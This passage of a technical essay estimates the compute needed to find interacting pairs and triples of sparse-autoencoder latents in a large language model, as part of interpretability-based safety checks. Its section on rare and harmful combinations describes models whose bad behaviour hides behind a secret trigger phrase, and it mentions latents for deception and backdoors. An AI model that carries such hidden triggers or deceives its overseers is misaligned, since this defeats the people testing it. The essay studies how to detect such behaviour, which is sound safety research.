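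A fast search for pairs would break this rule. Splitting a puzzle's 44 variables into two halves of 22 gives each half about 4.2 million possible sets of answers, roughly the number of latents in the reference dictionary. Each set becomes a vector of zeros and ones, with a one for every condition it fails to meet by itself. Two sets, one from each half, solve the puzzle if at least one of them meets each condition, which makes the dot product of their vectors zero.

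Comparing all pairs takes about 2^44 steps, the same as trying every answer. If a program could always find such a pair in n^1.9 steps, it would solve puzzles with v variables in about 2^(0.95v) steps, and the hypothesis would be false. *Subquadratic Algorithms for Succinct Stable Matching* (2015) shows how to turn the search for a zero dot product into a search for the largest dot product.

The result holds for quite short vectors. *On The Hardness of Approximate and Exact (Bichromatic) Maximum Inner Product* (2018) states it for any length that grows faster than log n, and log₂ n is 22 for the reference dictionary. *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026) gives a similar limit for finding the two points farthest apart.

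Building an index in advance doesn't avoid the problem. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) shows this by dividing the vectors into many small sets and indexing each one. Small indexes are quick to build, so if lookups were always fast, looking up every vector in every index would be a fast search for pairs.

These limits apply to the hardest inputs, and a dictionary may be much easier. Vectors made from a difficult puzzle can include huge numbers of near-solutions, each breaking just one condition, so the best pair barely differs from the rest. Karppa and colleagues show that, under the hypothesis, the possible saving shrinks to nothing as the gap between the strong pairs and the background closes. A wide gap, such as a pair of latents at 0.9 against a background near zero, permits a large saving.

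Whether a whole dictionary has a gap between its strongest pairs and the rest depends on how many pairs have intermediate similarity. Families of related latents, or features that the SAE has split into several parts, could fill that range. The hypothesis concerns how the work grows as n increases, and doesn't imply that any particular size is impractical. Scoring every pair among 4 million directions takes under three minutes, even though the time grows quadratically.

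### Interactions that need model runs

All these methods need scores that a program can calculate from stored vectors or counts. But measuring a causal interaction requires running the model with both latents changed, so hashing can't use that effect to put two latents in the same bucket before the run.

The xyz algorithm comes closest to finding the strongest pairs without scoring the rest, since it can search the results of random removals for pairs that affect the outcome. But it saves very little, because nearly all the compute goes into running the model. With 100 active latents on a token, a reliable fit needs about 8,300 runs, or 1.7×10^17 FLOP for a text of 100 tokens. Comparing all 4,950 pairs with the results takes only about 8×10^7 FLOP, so eliminating that step entirely would reduce the total by about one part in 2 billion.

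Search can help decide which pairs to test. Suppose it selected 4 million pairs, one for each latent, by direction or co-firing. Testing each pair with four runs in each of 20 contexts would take 6.4×10^21 FLOP, or about six months on one GPU. That is a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to test every pair in one context. But the selection would work only as well as the chosen score predicts causal interaction, and a pair with a large interaction but an ordinary score would never be tested. The evidence that such scores predict interaction is weak, since Balcells and colleagues found correlation a poor guide to the effect of switching a latent off.

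## What does a cut-off save, and what does it lose?

A simpler way to choose which pairs to test is to set a cut-off and discard everything below it. The cut-off can apply to how often a latent fires, how often a pair fires together, or a pair's score. A program can drop a rare latent before it looks at any pairs, so a cut-off on latents saves compute as well as storage. It can't drop a pair for a low score until it has calculated the score, so a cut-off on scores only shortens the list of results.

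### Dropping rare latents

Keeping one latent in ten leaves one pair in a hundred and one triple in a thousand, because a pair remains only if both of its latents do, and a triple only if all three do.

| Reference case | All latents | Most active tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8×10^12 | 8×10^10 |
| Triples | 1.07×10^19 | 1.07×10^16 |
| Joint runs for every pair, 100-token text | 1.6×10^26 FLOP | 1.6×10^24 FLOP |
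| Joint runs for every triple, 100-token text | 2.1×10^32 FLOP | 2.1×10^29 FLOP |
| Sparse counting of pairs, 10^10 tokens | 5×10^13 updates | about 3.5×10^13 updates |

A thousand GPUs could do the joint runs that remain for pairs in about six weeks, but those for triples would still be infeasible. The cut-off saves little time in sparse counting, because little of that time goes to rare latents. If firing rates fall off as word frequencies do, about 84 of the 100 latents active on an average token belong to the most active tenth, and pairs among those 84 make up about 70% of the active pairs.

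The cut-off also removes latents that are not very rare. At the same firing rates, the least active latent in the top tenth would fire more than 150,000 times in 10^10 tokens, so the cut-off would remove a latent that fired 100,000 times, even though that is plenty of text for studying it.

A cut-off can also depend on the text being tested. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma 2 2B with one SAE for each of the 26 layers, or 425,984 latents in total. The researchers compared each original input with an altered version and scored each latent by how much its change in activation contributed to the change in output. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example had a nonzero score, because the rest had the same activation on both inputs. These are 2.5 to 7.3% of the latents, and the pairs among them are only 0.06 to 0.5% of all possible pairs.

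This cut-off loses nothing in a test that swaps activations between the two inputs, for the same reason that removing an inactive latent has no effect. But the remaining latents differ between examples, so the program has to select them again for each one.

### Ruling out triples by their pairs

A triple can't fire together more often than its least frequent pair, so a program searching for all triples with at least a given number of joint firings can skip any triple that contains a pair below that number. This is called the Apriori rule, after an algorithm that Agrawal and Srikant designed in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (1994) to find products that shoppers often buy together.

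For latents, the algorithm would first count the pairs and discard those below the minimum. It would then join surviving pairs that share a latent, so that (A, B) and (A, C) give the candidate triple (A, B, C), and delete the candidate if (B, C) did not survive. Finally, it would go back to the text and count the remaining triples. Earlier algorithms built their candidates from each shopping basket as they read it, and counted many combinations that turned out to be rare. Agrawal and Srikant report that their algorithm was about three times as fast on small problems and more than ten times as fast on large ones.

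With a minimum of 20 joint firings in the reference case, about 74 million pairs would reach the minimum by chance if all latents were independent and fired at the average rate. Joining these pairs would give about 900 million triples, and deleting any triple that contains a pair below the minimum would leave about 8,500 of the 1.07×10^19 possible triples. Checking which active pairs are on the list of pairs that reached the minimum takes about as long as counting them did, so the whole search would take a little over a day on one server, compared with 19 days for sparse counting of every triple.

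The cut-off would leave many more candidates in a real dictionary, because common latents often fire together. The roughly 10,000 latents that fire on at least one token in 1,400 would alone form 1.7×10^11 triples, nearly all of which would pass the cut-off.

The rule keeps every triple whose count reaches the minimum, but it can discard triples whose counts are lower yet far above chance. Three average latents should fire together by chance 0.00016 times in the sample, so five joint firings would be remarkable. Each pair in such a triple would typically fire together about 11 times, five with the third latent and six by chance, so a minimum of 20 would discard it. To catch every triple with five joint firings, the minimum for pairs must also be five. About 75% of independent pairs reach that, which leaves 42% of all triples, so the rule would save very little.

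### Interactions have no such rule

The Apriori rule works because adding a latent to a set never raises the set's count. Interaction strength, however, can rise or fall when a latent is added. In the parity example, three latents determine an output that no two of them predict. A weak pair interaction therefore doesn't justify skipping the triples that contain the pair.

Some statistical methods assume strong heredity, which means they consider the interaction of two variables only if they have already selected both variables individually. Nakagawa, Karasuyama and colleagues (2015) object in *Safe Feature Pruning for Sparse High-Order Interaction Models* that this rules out finding interactions between variables that have no strong effect by themselves.

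They propose a rule with a guarantee instead. It applies to the LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty, λ times the total size of the coefficients, to the prediction error. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero. Applied to latents, the model has one term for every latent, pair and triple. Each term is 1 on the tokens where all its latents fire and 0 elsewhere. Let r_t be the part of the outcome on token t that the fitted model fails to predict. A term's coefficient is zero if

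|Σ r_t| < λ,

where the sum runs over the tokens on which the term's latents all fire.

Adding a latent to the set can only remove tokens from this sum. Suppose A and B fire together on four tokens, where the unexplained parts are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, and λ is 1. The positive values add up to 0.8 and the negative ones to −0.6, so the sum over any selection of these tokens can't reach 1 or −1. Every triple that contains A and B must therefore have a coefficient of zero, and the program can skip them. The final values of r_t aren't available before the fit, so Nakagawa and colleagues first solve the problem for a larger penalty and use that solution to bound them.

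The paper tests the rule on 1,000 observations of 1,000 variables, with an outcome that was pure noise. When 95% of the entries were zero, the rule skipped 99.6% of the terms and cut the time from 3.6 hours to under three minutes. When 80% were zero, it skipped 95.6% and cut the time from 22 hours to 74 minutes. The slowest of seven real datasets, with 10,000 variables, took eight to ten hours. The paper gives the number of terms for 10,000 variables as more than 10^12, but the formula for triples gives 1.7×10^11.

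This method should suit latents, because an average one is off on 99.9975% of tokens. But 4 million latents form 64 million times as many triples as 10,000 variables do, so it isn't clear that the method would work at that scale. It would probably work badly on experiments that remove a random half of the latents, where the entries are denser than any Nakagawa and colleagues tried.

For a safety check, this rule is better than a plain frequency cut-off because it takes the outcome into account. It keeps a combination that fires on only a few tokens if the model's behaviour on those tokens is unusual enough. The rule guarantees that skipping terms doesn't change the result of the regression, but the regression itself may give a real interaction a coefficient of zero if λ is too high, and it always gives zero to a combination that never fires in the sample.

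### How high a score can chance produce?

A score cut-off should at least exclude the scores that unrelated latents produce by chance. For direction scores, a starting point is to treat unrelated latents as random directions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that when the number of dimensions, d, is large, the angles between random directions closely follow a bell curve centred on 90 degrees. The cosines are typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in the reference case.

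The largest of many random scores is much higher than a typical one. According to a result that Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, prove for random vectors, the highest cosine among n directions is approximately

2 √(ln n / d).

For 4 million directions, this is 0.12. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical size, so it would be extraordinary for two latents picked in advance, but it is unremarkable among 8×10^12 pairs. Statisticians use the same calculation to decide when a correlation is spurious. Cai and colleagues describe a correlation as spurious if it is below a level that the largest chance correlation would rarely exceed.

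Any other score has the same problem. With 8×10^12 pairs to test, keeping the probability of any false alarm to 5% requires a result about 7.7 standard deviations above what chance predicts, compared with 1.6 for a single test. Accepting a thousand false alarms lowers this only to 6.3. There are over a million times as many triples as pairs, but the threshold rises slowly with the number of tests, so triples require about 9.3 standard deviations.

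A threshold of 7.7 standard deviations is hard for causal interactions to meet. An average pair fires together about six times in the sample, so it can be tested in about six contexts. To pass, its average interaction would have to be about three times as large as the typical variation between contexts, even if that variation were known exactly. If the variation had to be estimated from six measurements, the interaction would have to be much larger.

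Real directions are not random, so 0.12 is too low a cut-off for a real dictionary. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) lists two common faults of SAEs that would produce closely related directions. An SAE may split one feature into several latents, or a latent may absorb a feature that often occurs with its own. The power laws measured on real dictionaries imply that squared scores are three to ten times as large as random ones, which makes typical scores 0.027 to 0.049. If the scores still followed a bell curve, between 75 million and 120 billion pairs would pass a cut-off of 0.12, compared with about one if the directions were random.

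A score above 0.12 therefore suggests that two directions are not random relative to each other, but not that the pair matters. A better comparison would use an artificial dictionary whose directions are random except that they favour the same parts of the activation space as the real ones. Real pairs that scored higher than every artificial pair would have something in common beyond favouring those parts of the space.

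### The length of the surviving list

People often set cut-offs by how many results they can handle. Keeping one pair in 3 million, as CoMet does, would leave 2.7 million pairs, or two for every three latents in the dictionary. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 22 years to read them at one minute per pair. A language model as large as the reference model would need 1.1×10^21 FLOP, or about a month on one GPU, to read 2,000 tokens of examples for each pair.

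Keeping the same proportion of triples would leave 3.6×10^12, nearly half the number of pairs in the dictionary. To get a list of 2.7 million triples, the program would have to keep only one in 4×10^12.

Published cut-offs based on the strength of an effect are far less strict. Koromilas and colleagues found non-negligible interaction strengths for 0.6% of the pairs they examined. Kendiukhov kept 2.5% of the possible connections in Geneformer, and Turner, Wu and Batson could remove 70% of the weights in their tiny model with little damage. Keeping 0.6% to 30% of the pairs in the reference case would leave between 4.7×10^10 and 2.4×10^12 pairs.

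The share of pairs left after a cut-off may well be smaller in larger dictionaries, because each latent may interact with a fairly constant number of others, whatever the dictionary's size. In the PolySAE dictionary, 292,361 pairs among 10,000 latents give each latent about 58 partners. With 58 partners each, 4 million latents would form only 1.2×10^8 pairs. A language model could read examples for all of these in under four years on one GPU, or in a day and a half on a thousand. If 0.6% of pairs remained instead, reading their examples would take 400 times as much compute, nearly as much as training the model.

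### Are interactions concentrated enough?

A short list is useful only if the pairs on it account for most of what the model does. Fillingham and colleagues built a benchmark, SCALAR, that tests this for connections between two SAEs at different points in a model. They estimate how strongly each earlier latent affects each later one by averaging the derivative of the later latent as the earlier activations are raised from zero to their actual values. They then keep only the strongest connections and use the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. They repeat this for different numbers of connections and plot the divergence against the number kept. The score is the area under that curve, so a low score means that few connections are enough.

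Most of the experiments used SAEs with 512 latents and a 216,000-parameter model trained on Shakespeare. Two such SAEs have 262,144 possible connections between them. In one version, Fillingham and colleagues compared the predictions with those of the uncut SAEs to reduce the effect of the SAEs' own reconstruction errors. Dividing these scores by the number of connections gives the average damage over all possible cut-offs. For TopK SAEs on either side of an MLP, this average ranged from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.39 in the third. The same cut-off could therefore be nearly harmless in one layer and quite damaging in another.

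Training can concentrate the connections, but it can also make reconstruction worse. Fillingham and colleagues also tested Jacobian SAEs, a design by Farnik and colleagues that penalises derivatives between latents. In the third layer, the strongest penalty reduced the average damage from 0.39 to 0.04, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, and the total score, which includes those errors, became 2.6 times as high. With the best penalty for each layer, the Jacobian design improved the total score by 8.5% over TopK SAEs. It helped in the two middle layers and did worse than TopK in the first and last.

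Fillingham and colleagues' design, the Staircase SAE, lets each later SAE reuse the latents of all the earlier ones, so a feature that persists through the model doesn't need a new latent at every layer. Across whole transformer layers, it improved the score relative to the number of possible connections by 63%. But it has many more possible connections, up to 5.2 million between two SAEs, and its total score was 29% worse than that of TopK SAEs. The total is the better guide to the length of a list, and Fillingham and colleagues point out that adding inactive latents can make the relative score look better. They also found a relative improvement in GPT-2 small, but it was smaller, at 39%.

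This evidence doesn't settle whether a cut-off of one in 3 million would work. The largest of the main tests had only 5.2 million possible connections, so that cut-off would have kept one or two at most. SCALAR also measures the effect of one latent on another, and the joint effect of two latents could be more or less concentrated. But the design of the SAE clearly matters, so a cut-off that works for one dictionary may fail for another trained on the same model.

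### Rare and harmful combinations

The most serious objection to frequency cut-offs is that they remove what a safety check most needs to find. A model that behaved badly in ordinary text would probably get caught without any analysis of latents. Bad behaviour that testing misses is more likely to depend on a rare combination, such as a secret trigger phrase together with a request for code. The latents for the phrase and the request might each be common enough to survive a cut-off on individual latents, but the pair might never fire together in the sample.

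A frequency cut-off relies on the assumption that strongly interacting pairs also tend to fire together often. There is no good evidence for this assumption, and PolySAE provides some indirect evidence against it. Its learned interaction strengths have almost no correlation with co-firing counts, which suggests that a cut-off would discard strong pairs about as often as weak ones. This evidence is indirect because the strengths come from a decoder rather than from tests of behaviour.

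Researchers can make rare pairs occur by putting a passage that activates one latent next to a passage that activates the other, or by having a model write text that combines the two subjects. They can also steer with both latents at once, which requires no suitable text. But making every pair occur takes at least as much compute as testing every pair, so researchers still have to choose which pairs to try.

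The choice of pairs could start from a list of latents that look dangerous, such as the ones Templeton and colleagues found for deception, backdoors and biological weapons. Testing m listed latents against all n latents in the dictionary takes about mn tests instead of n²/2. With 1,000 latents on the list and 4 million in the dictionary, this reduces the number of pairs 2,000-fold, regardless of how rarely the latents fire together.

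| Combinations, with 1,000 listed latents | Number | Joint runs on one 100-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed latents | 5×10^5 | 10^19 FLOP |
| One listed latent and any other | 4×10^9 | 8×10^22 FLOP |
| Three listed latents | 1.7×10^8 | 3.3×10^21 FLOP |
| Two listed latents and any other | 2×10^12 | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| One listed latent and any two others | 8×10^15 | 1.6×10^29 FLOP |

A thousand GPUs could test every pair that contains a listed latent in a little over two days, and one GPU could test all triples of listed latents in about three months. Fewer tests also produce fewer false alarms, so with 4×10^9 pairs the threshold for a result drops from 7.7 to 6.7 standard deviations above chance.

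The list does not help with combinations of latents that each look harmless, which were the main reason for checking pairs. A search from the list would test the latent for biding one's time with those for questions about the model itself only if someone had thought to put one of them on the list.

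## How do these costs compare with training the model itself?

A thousand GPUs for two days is more than most university groups can afford but a small expense for a company that trains large language models, so the compute used to train one of those models is a useful comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates from the hardware used and how long it ran that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. It estimates 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 4.6×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3.

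The largest known training run is Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Newer models may well have used more, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but developers often don't publish the figures. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Training the reference model takes 2×10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 and a twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4.

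These estimates of training compute are uncertain. When developers publish too little information, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would matter little here, because checking every triple takes many powers of ten more compute than checking every pair.

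### Six FLOP per parameter per token

On top of the 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass, training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. For every matrix in the model, this needs two more products, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the changes to the matrix itself. Each takes as much compute as the forward pass, so the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For the reference model, with 10^11 parameters and 3.3×10^13 tokens of training text, this gives

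6 × 10^11 × 3.3×10^13 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP.

Training therefore takes as much compute as running the finished model over 10^14 tokens, three times the length of the training text. One joint run of 100 tokens for each of the 8×10^12 pairs would total 8×10^14 tokens, which takes eight times as much compute as training. The number of parameters cancels out, so this ratio is the same for small and large models trained on the same amount of text.

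Compute can also be converted to money. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 GPU hours and cost $490 million, at rental prices of around $2 an hour. The estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. It works out to about $1 per 10^18 FLOP, so training the reference model would cost $20 million. At the slower rate of 4×10^14 FLOP per second, every price would be about 40% higher.

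### The costs side by side

| Reference case | FLOP | Share of training compute | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the directions of every pair | 6.6×10^16 | 3×10^-9 | 7 cents |
| Have a language model read about 2.7 million pairs | 1.1×10^21 | 0.005% | $1,100 |
| Run the model and SAE over 10^10 tokens to count joint firings | 2.3×10^21 | 0.01% | $2,300 |
| Train the dictionary on 4×10^10 tokens | 1.6×10^22 | 0.08% | $16,000 |
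| Joint runs for 1,000 listed latents with every other latent | 8×10^22 | 0.4% | $80,000 |
| Compare the directions of every triple | 8.7×10^22 | 0.4% | $87,000 |
| Joint runs for the active pairs on a million tokens | 10^23 | 0.5% | $100,000 |
| **Train the model** | **2×10^25** | **100%** | **$20 million** |
| Joint runs for every pair | 1.6×10^26 | 8 times | $160 million |
| Have a language model read about every pair | 3.2×10^27 | 160 times | $3.2 billion |
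| Joint runs for every triple | 2.1×10^32 | 10 million times | $210 trillion |

Joint runs here use one 100-token text, except those for active pairs, which use the context where each pair fires. The prices exclude storage and the sparse counting, which takes one server about 14 hours.

Every analysis that uses only the weights, or only the latents active together in a sample of text, takes less than 1% of the compute used for training. Running the model separately for every pair in the dictionary takes more compute than training, but that much compute exists. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, so eight would take under two weeks.

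Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest data centre is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 did 4×10^14 FLOP per second, the joint runs for all pairs would take about three days. The joint runs for all triples would take about 11,000 years and cost more than the world economy produces in a year.

### Training the dictionary

This analysis requires a trained dictionary, so the compute needed to train one is another useful comparison. The reference SAE's encoder and decoder have 4 million × 4,096 parameters each, or 3.3×10^10 in total, a third as many as the model. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the SAE on 4×10^10 tokens takes 7.9×10^21 FLOP. Running the model to produce the activation vectors takes another 8×10^21 FLOP.

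This dense estimate treats every latent as active on every token. A program for a TopK SAE can skip most of the work, because the decoder needs only the 100 active directions and only active latents receive corrections. Nearly all the remaining compute would go to multiplying each activation vector by the encoder, which takes a sixth of the dense estimate. Running the model would then use the most compute.

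*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives a timing that we can use to check the dense formula. For SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, it reports that eight TPUv3 chips (Google's alternative to GPUs) processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. With vectors of 3,584 numbers, as in Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 2.3×10^13 FLOP for that batch. Doing that much computation in 45 milliseconds would take about 52% of the chips' top speed, close to the 50.8% that the paper reports.

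Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, but if it were 12,288, as in GPT-3, training the dictionary would have taken about 9×10^22 FLOP by the dense formula, or slightly under 0.5% of GPT-4's training compute. This excludes the compute used to run GPT-4.

Comparing directions takes far less compute than this. Training a dictionary of n latents on T tokens takes 12ndT FLOP, and comparing every pair of its directions takes n²d. The comparison takes less compute as long as n is below 12T, which is 480 billion latents for 4×10^10 tokens, so anyone with enough compute to train a dictionary can also compare all its pairs. But joint runs for every pair take about 10,000 times as much compute as training the dictionary, including the compute for running the model.

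A larger dictionary has more parameters and needs more training text. Gao and colleagues found that an SAE with n latents, trained on GPT-4, needs a number of tokens that grows as about n^0.65 before it stops improving. Training compute therefore grows as about n^1.65, so doubling the dictionary roughly triples the training compute and quadruples the number of pairs. They point out that this trend must break eventually, because the number of tokens per latent would approach zero.

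### How much would all the features cost?

The 0.08% figure is for one dictionary of 4 million latents at one layer. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding a complete set of features for every layer would take much more compute than training the model. They wrote that this "won't be tenable" and called for significantly more efficient algorithms. Their suggestions include reducing the compute SAEs need by using only part of the network on each token, and making SAEs learn rare features from less data.

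The trend that Gao and colleagues found suggests that this judgement is right. Suppose 40 billion tokens are about enough to train a dictionary of 16 million latents, and the reference model has 100 layers, each with its own dictionary. Training the dictionaries would then take as much compute as training the model if each had about 50 million latents, only about 50% more than Anthropic's largest. Even dictionaries of that size may be far too small. Training dictionaries ten times the size of Anthropic's largest for every layer would take about 24 times as much compute as training the model.

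In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He also assumed 100 layers, and estimated that SAEs that expand the model 32-fold would take 32 times its training compute. He called the estimate naive but right in direction. A hundred reference dictionaries would have 33 times as many parameters as the model, about the same ratio as in his example, but they would train on 800 times less text. Training them would therefore take only 4% of the model's training compute. Burget's figure would be more accurate if SAEs had to train on nearly all the model's training text to learn the rarest features.

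### What published suites used

Google has trained dictionaries for every layer of several models. The first suite, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, with over 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the latents to overlap. Counting versions with different numbers of active latents, the suite has more than 2,000 SAEs. Training them took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, which would be at least 6×10^22 FLOP.

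Google DeepMind (2024) estimates that the same work took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. That training compute excludes generating the distillation labels, which are a larger model's predictions that Gemma 2 9B learned from. The share is nearly 200 times that of the reference dictionary because the suite covers many layers and three places within most of them, and because Gemma 2 9B took much less compute to train than the reference model.

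Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 22 petabytes (22,000 terabytes) of activation vectors for the suite. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 110 terabytes. They calculated that keeping the vectors for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once. So keeping the vectors from SAE training makes sense if the same team plans to count joint firings later. They note that generating vectors as needed is better when disk space is short, or when the researchers already know exactly which SAEs they want.

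Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The 16-terabyte table of pair scores for the reference case would take up about 1/7,000 of the project's storage, while a table of triple scores would need nearly 200 times that storage.

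### A hundred layers

Analysing pairs between layers greatly increases the compute and storage needed. A hundred reference dictionaries have 400 million latents in total, which form 10^4 times as many pairs and 10^6 times as many triples as one dictionary.

| Share of training compute | One layer | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the directions of every pair | 3×10^-9 | 0.003% |
| Run the model and SAEs over 10^10 tokens | 0.01% | 0.2% |
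| Train the dictionaries | 0.08% | 4% |
| Compare the directions of every triple | 0.4% | 4,400 times |
| Joint runs for every pair | 8 times | 80,000 times |
| Have a language model read about every pair | 160 times | 1.6 million times |

The second row rises much less than the number of pairs because the model needs to run only once for all the layers. Counting becomes harder, because with 100 active latents in each layer, each token has 10,000 firings and about 5×10^7 pairs. Sparse counting over 10^10 tokens would therefore take one server 16 years, or a thousand servers six days. Storing two bytes for each pair would take 160 petabytes, about one and a half times what Gemma Scope 2 stored.

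Published suites of dictionaries are already large enough for this to matter. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the residual stream at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. Together these have 5.5 million latents and 1.5×10^13 pairs, nearly twice as many pairs as in the reference case.

Many pairs between layers would be repeats, because the same feature often appears in several layers. If every feature appeared in ten layers and a program could merge the copies, the number of pairs would fall 100-fold. Dictionaries that span several layers, such as crosscoders, do some of this merging during training, but they are harder to train. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the technical paper on Google's suite of the same name, explains that each added layer increases both compute and memory.

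### Reading about the pairs

A score doesn't explain what a pair means, so a reader has to look at examples of it, and with 8×10^12 pairs that reader would have to be a language model. If it is as large as the reference model, reading 2,000 tokens of examples takes 20 times as much compute as testing the pair with a joint run on 100 tokens. Reading examples of every pair would therefore take 160 times as much compute as training. Reading examples of only the 2.7 million pairs that pass a cut-off of one in 3 million would cost about as much as a laptop.

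A smaller reader would need proportionally less compute. Another way to reduce compute would be to write a short description of each latent once, which takes about 1.6×10^21 FLOP at 2,000 tokens per latent. If the reader then judged each pair from its two descriptions, totalling 100 tokens, the compute for all pairs would fall from 160 to 8 times that of training. Also using a reader a tenth the size of the reference model would reduce it to 0.8 times. However, the reader's input would no longer include the passages where the two latents fire together, so its account of how they combine would be a guess.

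There are also reasons to use more than 2,000 tokens. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one they were studying, to rate how well passages matched their descriptions of latents. A larger model may detect more, but the compute it needs rises with its size.

Descriptions also need checking, which can take more compute than writing them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" covers every case where the latent fires, so it can score well even though it also covers many cases where the latent is silent. Catching this mistake requires testing the description on text where the latent doesn't fire. One method has GPT-4 predict the latent's activations from the description, which Gao and colleagues call "extremely expensive" for this purpose.

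They instead tried a method that needs much less compute, which describes each latent as a set of short token patterns. It takes passages on which the latent fires, finds the shortest ending of each passage that still activates the latent, and tests which tokens can be swapped for a blank. These patterns can express much less than a sentence. They are also unlikely to describe what two abstract latents mean together, which a safety check of pairs would need.

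### Which assumptions matter most

The size of the dictionary matters most, because the number of joint runs needed to cover every pair grows with its square. These runs would take half as much compute as training the model for a dictionary of 1 million latents, and about 580 times as much for one of 34 million.

The design of the test matters nearly as much. Measuring only the effect on the next word reduces the compute for the joint runs from 8 times the training compute to 4% of it, while testing each pair with 20 combinations of the other latents raises it to 160 times. Whether the search seems feasible therefore depends on how thoroughly one thinks each pair needs testing.

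The length of the training text has a smaller effect. For n latents, tests of L tokens and D tokens of training text, joint runs for every pair take

n²L / (6D)

times as much compute as training. Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B implies about 1.6×10^13 tokens of training text, half as many as the reference model. For a model trained on that much text, the same joint runs would take 17 times the training compute instead of 8. Faster GPUs reduce the time and price of every item, but don't change its share of training.

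For a more recent model trained with 25 times the reference model's compute, on five times as much text and with five times as many parameters, the joint runs for 4 million latents would fall to 1.6 times the training compute. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and a dictionary of 9 million latents would bring the ratio back to 8. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, split evenly between parameters and text, dictionaries need to grow by only about 50% a year to keep the ratio from falling.
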